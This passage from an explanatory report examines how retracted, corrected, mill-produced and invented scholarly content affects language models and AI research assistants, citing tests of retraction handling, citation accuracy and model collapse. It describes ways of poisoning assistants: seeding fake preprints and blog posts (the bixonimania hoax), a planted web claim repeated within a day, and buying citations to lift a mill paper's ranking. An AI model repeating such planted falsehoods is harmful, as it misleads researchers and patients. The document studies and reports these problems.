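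False claims of retraction were rare. When the same models read the titles and abstracts of about 34,000 papers that no journal had retracted, they made 28 such claims among some 48,800 clear answers, or 0.06%. But retractions are rarer still. Suppose that three papers in 10,000 are retracted, as in peS2o, and that a model recognises 18% of them:

- correct claims of retraction: 3 × 18% ≈ 0.5
- false claims: 9,997 × 0.06% ≈ 6

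Only about one claim in 12 would be right. A person who wants to know whether a journal has retracted a paper should look it up.

Asking a model to find the flaws doesn't work well either. Thelwall asked the three models whether published papers contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma flagged 97–100% of the papers in each of the eight journals. Thelwall checked the alleged errors in 30 papers by hand. Two papers had problems that seemed plausible, and the other claims were wrong or minor.

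### Tests on corrected laws

A retraction concerns a whole paper, so it is hard to write a question that shows which version a model has learned. Corrected laws are easier to test, because the published and corrected texts may differ by one word or number. Gracia wrote 59 questions about European Union laws with serious corrections and put them to five models without supplying any documents.

More than half of the 295 answers matched neither version. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) matched the uncorrected version. For one rule about plastics that touch food, all five models gave the uncorrected version, in which a certain test is not mandatory, although the corrected text requires it. Only one of the 295 answers was some form of "I don't know."

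Gracia found no clear evidence that training on uncorrected text makes a language model favour errors. In one legal corpus, 95.5% of the corrections that Gracia could test were missing. Gracia compared a model trained on a collection that included this corpus with the general model it came from. Each model scored 1,602 pairs of published and corrected passages. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would favour the erroneous version at least five percentage points more often, but it favoured that version in 53.0% of pairs and the general model did so in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

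This is one of the few direct tests of whether uncorrected text in a real corpus makes a model worse. It found no effect, but it doesn't rule one out. The general model had trained on web pages that may have included the same laws, which would hide a difference. Each law may also have appeared too few times for either model to learn its exact wording.

Another test gave more encouraging results, but only when the passages were dated and labelled. Gracia showed the five models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second, and when Gracia reversed the order, they chose the same version in only 44 of 236 pairs. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger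 models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose correctly 65% of the time.

That test was easy because the label practically gave the answer, but it does show that the larger models can use a correction if one comes with the text.

### Will models learn today's invented references?

Papers now contain many references that language models invented, and later models will train on those papers. Zhao and colleagues warn that false references threaten future research because people and AI systems draw on the existing literature. Presumably, each generation of models will therefore learn references that the previous one invented.

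A model can reproduce an invented reference from its training data only if the reference gets into a paper, stays in the corpus after preparation, and appears often enough for the model to memorize it. An estimated 146,932 invented references got into papers in 2025. The peS2o corpus drops reference lists, but PDFs converted into running text may keep them.

Language models probably won't learn to repeat most of the invented references in their training data. Different models seldom invent the same title, so a typical invented reference will appear in only one paper. Galactica, a language model trained on text with specially marked citations, correctly recalled only 13.8% of the real papers that its training data mentioned once.

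Even a model that copied its training text perfectly would repeat few invented citations. If 0.27% of the references in a corpus were to works that do not exist, the rate in PubMed Central in August 2025, a model that reproduced the corpus's proportions would cite such works in 0.27% of its references. At the rate on SSRN, it would be 1.9%. The five models from 2026 that Topaz and colleagues tested without web search invented 35.3% of their references, so nearly all of these must be new guesses rather than copies from the training text.

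In that test, the models almost never reproduced an invented reference from the original passage. This is only weak evidence against a loop, because many of the passages may have appeared after the models' training data ended.

The newest models also seem to invent fewer references than older ones, even though invented references have become more common in papers. Developers have changed much else in the meantime, but a strong feedback loop between papers and models would have raised the rate at which models invent references.

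A feedback loop is more plausible when many papers cite the same invented work, such as Elsevier's phantom article. A model may memorize the citation for such a work better than those for most real papers.

Stock names such as Elena Vasquez could create a feedback loop more easily than titles could. The Zenodo records under such names will give a later model trained on them more evidence that Vasquez is an expert.

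A sentence that cites a non-existent work may matter more than the entry in the reference list, because a model can learn a false claim from the sentence even if the training corpus has no reference lists.

### Does general ability decline?

A model that learned a few thousand false facts might still write, reason and program as well as before. Tian and Rizoiu tested general ability with MMLU, a standard exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from algebra to law. They trained copies of one model further on false statements, about capitals in one run and the spleen in another. They trained other copies on true statements instead.

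| Subject of the training | Change from the original model | Difference from truthful training |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −4.39 points | −0.31 points |
| Spleen | −8.01 points | −0.21 points |

The models got clearly worse after training on false statements, but they got almost as much worse after training on true ones, so falsehood doesn't explain most of the decline. The cause is probably that narrow, repetitive training makes a model forget other things. For capitals, the difference between training on false and true statements was 0.31 points, which is small enough to be chance.

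Standard medical benchmarks did not detect Alber and colleagues' corrupted models, NYU Langone reports, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores alone can't show that a medical model is safe. Although a good score suggests that a model's general ability is intact, it is poor evidence that the model has learned nothing false about a particular drug.

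In Laï-king and Paroubek's experiment, selecting papers by their journal's impact also made no real difference to performance on general biomedical tasks. These results don't rule out that quality sometimes matters, because nobody seems to have trained two otherwise identical models on a real corpus, one with its flawed papers and one without.

### Model collapse

Another concern is that models will increasingly train on text that other models wrote. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Shumailov and colleagues showed that training indiscriminately on such text causes "irreversible defects". Rare events disappear from the data and the model's output becomes narrower, which researchers call model collapse.

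Sampling explains much of the loss. Suppose that one in every 1,000 references in real papers is to a certain obscure study, and that a model has learned this proportion exactly. The model writes 1,000 references, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them is to the obscure study is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the study is missing, neither the second model nor any later model in the chain can learn about it. Famous works survive because they appear many times in every sample.

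The chain in this example throws away all the real papers after the first step. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models no longer collapsed when researchers kept the real data and added the synthetic text to it. This is closer to what happens with scholarly papers, because those from before ChatGPT are still available and a developer can include them in every new corpus.

Later work has qualified that reply. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating all the synthetic data can avoid collapse but still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a review from August 2026, concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone, and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. The required share is still disputed. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical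 grounds that models need more human data than earlier work implied, and that adding a small fixed share each time is not enough.

Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Some researchers reserve the word for a model that gets worse with every generation until it is useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for any model with a significantly larger error than it would have had with the same amount of natural data. A model can easily meet the second definition without meeting the first.

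The most alarming result is a proof of "strong model collapse", which *Context Collapse* also describes. The proof implies that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. Web corpora have probably contained more than that for some time, yet newer models have continued to improve. The proof's assumptions may not hold for real training, or developers may filter and select their data well enough to avoid the problem.

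Model collapse is also only loosely related to flawed papers, because the theory concerns text that models wrote, whether or not it is true. It covers accurate papers that authors polished with a chatbot, which are partly synthetic, but not fraudulent papers that people wrote by hand. Papers are also a small part of most corpora. Even if models wrote every mill paper and mills produced 1% of papers, those papers would supply only about 0.02% of Dolma's tokens, far less than the AI-written text that web pages could add.

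## AI research assistants that search and cite the literature

Even if a flawed paper has little effect in training, an AI research assistant may find it in a search and base an answer on it and a dozen other papers. Elicit, Consensus, SciSpace and Ai2 ScholarQA are designed for researchers and search mainly scholarly databases. Perplexity and the "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini search the wider web.

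### From a question to a cited answer

A general chatbot asked whether amber glasses help nurses sleep after night shifts may answer without searching. The model usually determines when to search, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes those decisions as inconsistent. Without a search, the model writes from memory and may invent its references.

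When an AI research assistant turns a question into search queries, their wording affects which papers turn up. A query like "amber glasses improve sleep" is closer to the abstract of a paper that found an improvement than to the abstract of one that found none. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that retrieval therefore favours positive results. Authors make this worse by leaving negative findings out of their abstracts. Paper mills presumably benefit, since their templates tend to produce positive results.

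The software then runs the queries against an index. The index may contain retracted papers that aren't marked as retracted, mill papers, and fake records like those on Zenodo, and it may lack important papers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven deep research agents each had five attempts to find up to 20 articles from before 2005 on how a heart muscle protein binds calcium. The best agent missed about half of the papers that experts had listed. Edison, an agent designed for literature searches, found only 29.5% even though it wrote the longest reports (about 10,000 words on average), so a long report doesn't prove that the search was thorough. This task was probably harder than most because it asked a narrow question about old papers. Of the real papers that the agents cited, 37%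 were not freely accessible, so the agents may have seen only the abstracts.

Next, the software ranks what it has found, and here bought citations can do harm. Take an invented ranking rule that adds a bonus for citations to a relevance score between 0 and 1:

score = relevance + 0.1 × log₁₀(1 + citations)

| Paper | Relevance | Citations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trial | 0.80 | 19 | 0.93 |
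| Mill paper | 0.78 | 9 | 0.88 |
| Mill paper after buying 50 citations | 0.78 | 59 | 0.96 |
| Off-topic paper with 1,800 sneaked citations | 0.62 | 1,800 | 0.95 |

Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 citations for $300, which would be enough to rank the mill paper above the honest trial. An assistant that reads only the top ten papers may then miss the trial altogether. Google Scholar lists citation counts among its ranking factors, but it is less clear how much weight AI assistants give them. Language models that recommend papers from memory also favour highly cited ones, so a ranking that rewards citations would add to an existing bias.

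The model then reads the best-ranked papers, or extracts from them. If one of them is the invented paper on nurses' sleep, the model may repeat its false claim about Tilby's findings. It may also cite the imaginary trial by Okonjo and Feld, so searching doesn't fully protect an assistant from non-existent references. Padded references matter less at this stage, because a model has little reason to mention cement deliveries in an answer about glasses.

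Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations to its sentences. Summaries tend to lose qualifications, so a trial of 40 nurses on one ward can become a finding about shift workers. Chauhan cites a 2025 study in which language models overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases and were nearly five times as likely as human writers to do so.

Chauhan estimates the combined bias towards positive findings in systems that also generate and evaluate hypotheses at about 2.18, by multiplying 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automatic evaluation. A bias in this direction is plausible, but its size is unknown because the multipliers are rough guesses based on related studies and nobody has measured them in a working system.

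### How often the citations support the answer

Assistants that search now seldom cite works that don't exist, but many of their citations still fail to support the text. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved questions in biomedicine, and almost every citation led to a real record. A language model compared the title and abstract of each cited work with the claim. It rated 15.9% of the real references as not supporting the claim at all and another 28.1% as "partial".

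That is about twice the 8.0% rate of major quotation errors that Baethge and Jergas found in medical papers. The difference doesn't seem to come from checking claims against abstracts, which may omit supporting details, because a second check against the full text of 149 cited works gave 16.1%. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 22%. The agents also had a harder task than most authors, since nobody has yet published the answer to an unsolved question. Still, a reader can expect about three of every 20 such citations not to support the claim they are cited for.

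*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found the same pattern in research reports by 14 language models. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but the reports scored lowest on factual accuracy, the third quality measured. When the models searched more deeply, accuracy fell and the links stayed as good as before. Telling an assistant to read more sources may therefore make its citations less accurate even though they look more thorough.

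Other measurements vary with the test and the product. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. On a 2025 set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 set of 100 tasks drawn from Perplexity usage, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The 65% is a score against a marking scheme, so it doesn't mean 35% of the citations were wrong. Neither test was limited to scholarly papers, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

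### Two tests with retracted papers

A citation can support its sentence and still mislead the reader if a journal has retracted the paper. A team that included the medical researcher Weikuan Gu asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

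In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four research tools questions based on the same 21 retracted papers. None of their answers mentioned a retraction.

| Tool | Retracted papers used | What its maker said |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 5 | It removes papers that OpenAlex marks as retracted and was adding other sources |
| Perplexity | 11 | It does not claim to be 100% accurate |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 | It did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers |
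| Consensus | 18 | It had lacked good retraction data and has since added several sources |

The questions came from the retracted papers themselves, so the test measures how the tools answer questions about the exact subject of a retracted paper, not how often retracted papers appear in ordinary answers. Elicit's low number may be partly because it never indexed some of the papers and so couldn't cite them.

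Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues at the Medical University of Graz ran a broader test between June and September 2025 and published it in May 2026 as *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. The set included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper on autism. For each paper, they asked nine free tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. Then they asked whether a journal had retracted the paper, and why. They asked every question twice.

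| Tool | All five answers right (of 15 papers) | In a topic overview without a warning (of 15) | Ratings that changed on repetition (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |

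The three zeros for research tools probably make them look worse than they are. A tool would score zero even if it answered four of the five questions correctly for every paper. A program that searches the contents of papers may also have no way to look up why a journal retracted one. Calling a paper "heavily criticized" also counted as wrong.

The topic overviews are a better guide to ordinary use, because most people don't ask about retractions. In them, research tools presented the retracted paper without a warning in 20 of 45 cases (44%), a poor result for products sold to researchers, while general chatbots did so in 23 of 90 (26%). Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these research tools rely on databases that their makers don't regularly check against retraction records.

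Fifteen papers are too few to rank the individual tools. A chatbot may also have left out a retracted paper because it never found the paper, rather than because it detected the retraction. In a later test by the same team, the tools found comparable unretracted papers in up to 90% of cases, but that test used newer versions of the tools.

Both tests used products as they were in mid-2025, and nobody seems to have repeated either on current versions. The Graz team tested only free versions, so paying users may have had better results even then.

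### Where the warning gets lost

The librarian Aaron Tay tried to find out why some tools miss retractions. He first tested several tools on a 2020 paper about mentoring in science whose retraction had attracted wide attention. Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA and the deep research tools mentioned the retraction, but SciSpace, Undermind and two other assistants summarised the paper without a warning. Scopus AI left the paper out of its results.

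Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* describes a harder test with another 2020 paper, which its journal had retracted quietly after a reader found errors in the analysis. This time Ai2 ScholarQA gave no warning. Its earlier warning probably came from other papers that discussed the first retraction, and no paper had discussed the second. OpenAI's and Gemini's deep research tools found a Retraction Watch post about the second paper and reported the retraction.

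Undermind did the reverse, missing the famous retraction and reporting the obscure one, because its metadata included "RETRACTED" only in the obscure paper's title.

Elicit, SciSpace and scite's assistant hardly retrieved the second paper. Tay found it in SciSpace only after filtering the results by year and journal. He suspects that some tools rank retracted papers lower, and that the first paper overcame this because of strengths such as its more than 40 citations. If he is right, a citation seller could help a retracted paper return to an assistant's answers. But he is guessing from two papers, and Elicit may not have indexed the second one.

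A retraction warning can also be lost after retrieval. The scite and Primo assistants had records that correctly marked a paper as retracted, but their answers cited it without saying so. The model that writes the answer can't use a label in the search results if the software never passes it on.

Assistants can also miss retractions in uploaded files. Tay gave several assistants a PDF of the retracted paper, and they summarised it without a warning. Most did the same with a copy that had "RETRACTED" stamped in large letters across its pages. Google's NotebookLM detected the stamp only when he asked whether the paper was retracted.

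### The invented disease

The best-known case of AI assistants repeating a false paper involves an invented disease. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up bixonimania, a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how false information gets into language models. She chose a mild condition to limit any harm and a name no doctor should believe, since "mania" is a psychiatric term.

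The team published blog posts on Medium, the first in March 2024, and then two fake papers on Preprints.org, in late April and early May. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. It gives the wavelengths of its "blue" light as 500–700 nanometres, which range from green to red. Two works in its reference list mention bixonimania in their titles but are dated 2023, before the disease was invented, so they are non-existent references.

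By mid-April 2024, chatbots were describing the disease as real, according to ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026). Gemini advised users to see an eye doctor, and Perplexity said one person in 90,000 had it. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

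Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that a chatbot given only the symptoms would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies. It would suggest bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light.

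In November 2024 the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study by dermatologists in India of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). The paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint.

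None of the usual checks on references would have caught this. The preprint existed, its link worked, it was on the right subject, and it said what the dermatologists cited it for. To catch the problem, somebody had to read the preprint or notice that the disease was unfamiliar. It isn't known whether the dermatologists found the preprint through a chatbot or an ordinary search.

The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026 after an enquiry from *Nature*, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that the paper had three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease, and that the editors no longer trust the accuracy or origin of the work. The authors disagree with the decision. The notice doesn't identify the other two references, but one may be a paper on the concept of stress, which the dermatologists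 cited for a sign of thyroid disease.

Retraction seems harsh if the patients and measurements were real, because the study's results didn't depend on the sentence about bixonimania. The editors may have had other doubts they didn't publish. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it, for "fabricated and non-authentic content" (*Withdrawn*).

### Search or training?

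ThePrint and Osmanovic Thunström both attribute the chatbots' answers at least partly to training on Common Crawl. This is unlikely for the first answers, because a developer has to collect text, train a model for weeks or months and test it before release. A chatbot in use in April 2024 can hardly have learned from a blog post published that March, whereas a search engine can find a new page within hours. The first preprint appeared only on 26 April, so the mid-April answers must have drawn on the blogs and not on either fake paper.

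In a more recent hoax, in February 2026, a journalist published an article on a personal website claiming to be the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim within 24 hours, according to the account quoted in Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Despite that title, the tools can't have learned the claim through training that quickly.

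Search may not explain every answer about bixonimania. A model asked about an unfamiliar disease may generate plausible details as if the disease were real, which could account for Perplexity's figure of "one in 90,000". But such guessing can't explain answers that mentioned the disease before the user did.

Training is a more likely explanation for newer models, because those released in 2025 or later may well have trained on the preprints and the *Cureus* paper. Tangermann reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT's answer to *Nature* was that bixonimania was probably made up, and that a few days later ChatGPT described it as real. ChatGPT may have searched on only one occasion, or found different pages. The reversal could also be chance, since chatbots often vary their answers.

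The simplest test would be to ask each model about the disease with search switched off. That test should have been done in 2024, because newer training data also contains news reports that the disease is fake. But those reports help users. By the end of February 2026, a commenter on Schneier's blog had asked the chatbot Grok about the hot-dog contest and received an accurate account of the hoax. An assistant that finds a false page within a day can find a published correction just as quickly.

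A search can make weak evidence look stronger. An assistant that retrieved both the *Cureus* paper and the preprint would have had two sources for bixonimania, one of them peer-reviewed, but the paper's only evidence was the preprint. Chauhan uses the term "ghost evidence" for the same problem across many AI-written papers that all draw on the same faulty literature.

### A score for handling retractions

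Chauhan proposes that tests of AI systems for science include a retraction-aware score:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

Suppose an assistant's answer about amber glasses has eight supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers. The answer clearly marks one as retracted but not the other, Prewitt's. Only Prewitt's counts against the assistant, so the score is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. A neutral mention of a retracted paper in a history of the subject would not count against it either.

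The formula ignores citations that support no claim, so an assistant can't raise its score by padding its list. But adding 12 sound papers that support the answer would raise the score to 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, even if the main conclusion still depended on Prewitt's invented data. An answer with no citations scores 1, because Chauhan sets the denominator to 1 in that case.

Nearly every system will also score high on ordinary questions. Chauhan expects a score of about 0.998 for a system that cites broadly from PubMed or Semantic Scholar, which means one retracted paper in 500 citations. That rate is several times the share of papers that journals have retracted, and the basis for it is unclear. If it is right, an answer with 12 citations would have a 2.4% chance of including a retracted paper. The score is therefore useful mainly for subjects that are disputed or have a lot of fraud. Chauhan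 cites a study in which ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells.

Even on such questions, the score can understate a large improvement. MIT Technology Review repeated its test of Consensus in August 2025, after the company had added retraction data, and the number of retracted papers Consensus cited fell from 18 to 5. If each of the 21 answers had ten supporting citations, the score would have risen only from 0.91 to 0.98. The share of answers that rely on at least one unmarked retracted paper would be easier to understand, and a tool could not improve it by adding more citations.

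### What would help

The Consensus result is the best evidence that live retraction data works, but it covers only one product and 21 papers. The company may also have known which papers the magazine had used, so a new set of papers would make a fairer test.

No source of retraction data is complete. Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch told MIT Technology Review that people would have to do everything by hand to make a database accurate and comprehensive, which nobody can afford. Publishers also mark retractions in different ways, and unmarked copies of retracted papers remain online. Chatbots are a poor substitute for a database. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots recognised fewer than half of the retracted papers in a list.

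Once an assistant has good data on retractions, its developer can remove retracted papers or label them. Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant remove them, which is simple and hard to get wrong. Labenbacher and colleagues think removal suits tools for reviewing evidence, but that general chatbots should label retracted papers because some users have good reasons to read about them. Removal also means that users who already know a paper won't learn from the assistant that it was retracted.

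For developers who choose labels, Tay recommends that an ordinary program add the word "retracted" to the citation, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model. The software should also give the model the retraction notice. This seems promising, since dates and labels helped the models that Gracia tested on corrected laws. When a user uploads a PDF, the software could extract its DOI and look it up.

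Retraction data doesn't identify flawed papers that journals haven't retracted. MIT Technology Review reports that Oransky and others want models to have more context, such as peer reviews and comments from PubPeer. Such comments could warn users about suspected paper-mill articles years before a retraction. But an assistant that treated every complaint as proven could discredit sound papers.

It would help readers catch references that don't support the claims they're attached to if assistants showed the relevant passage for each sentence. Comparing a sentence with a short passage takes seconds, much less time than finding that passage in a 20-page paper. Nobody seems to have measured how many more errors readers catch this way. An assistant can't show passages from the full text of a paper it can't open, and a passage helps only if the source is sound. A reader who checked a chatbot's claim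 about bixonimania against the preprint's abstract would have found that the two agreed, even though the disease was made up.
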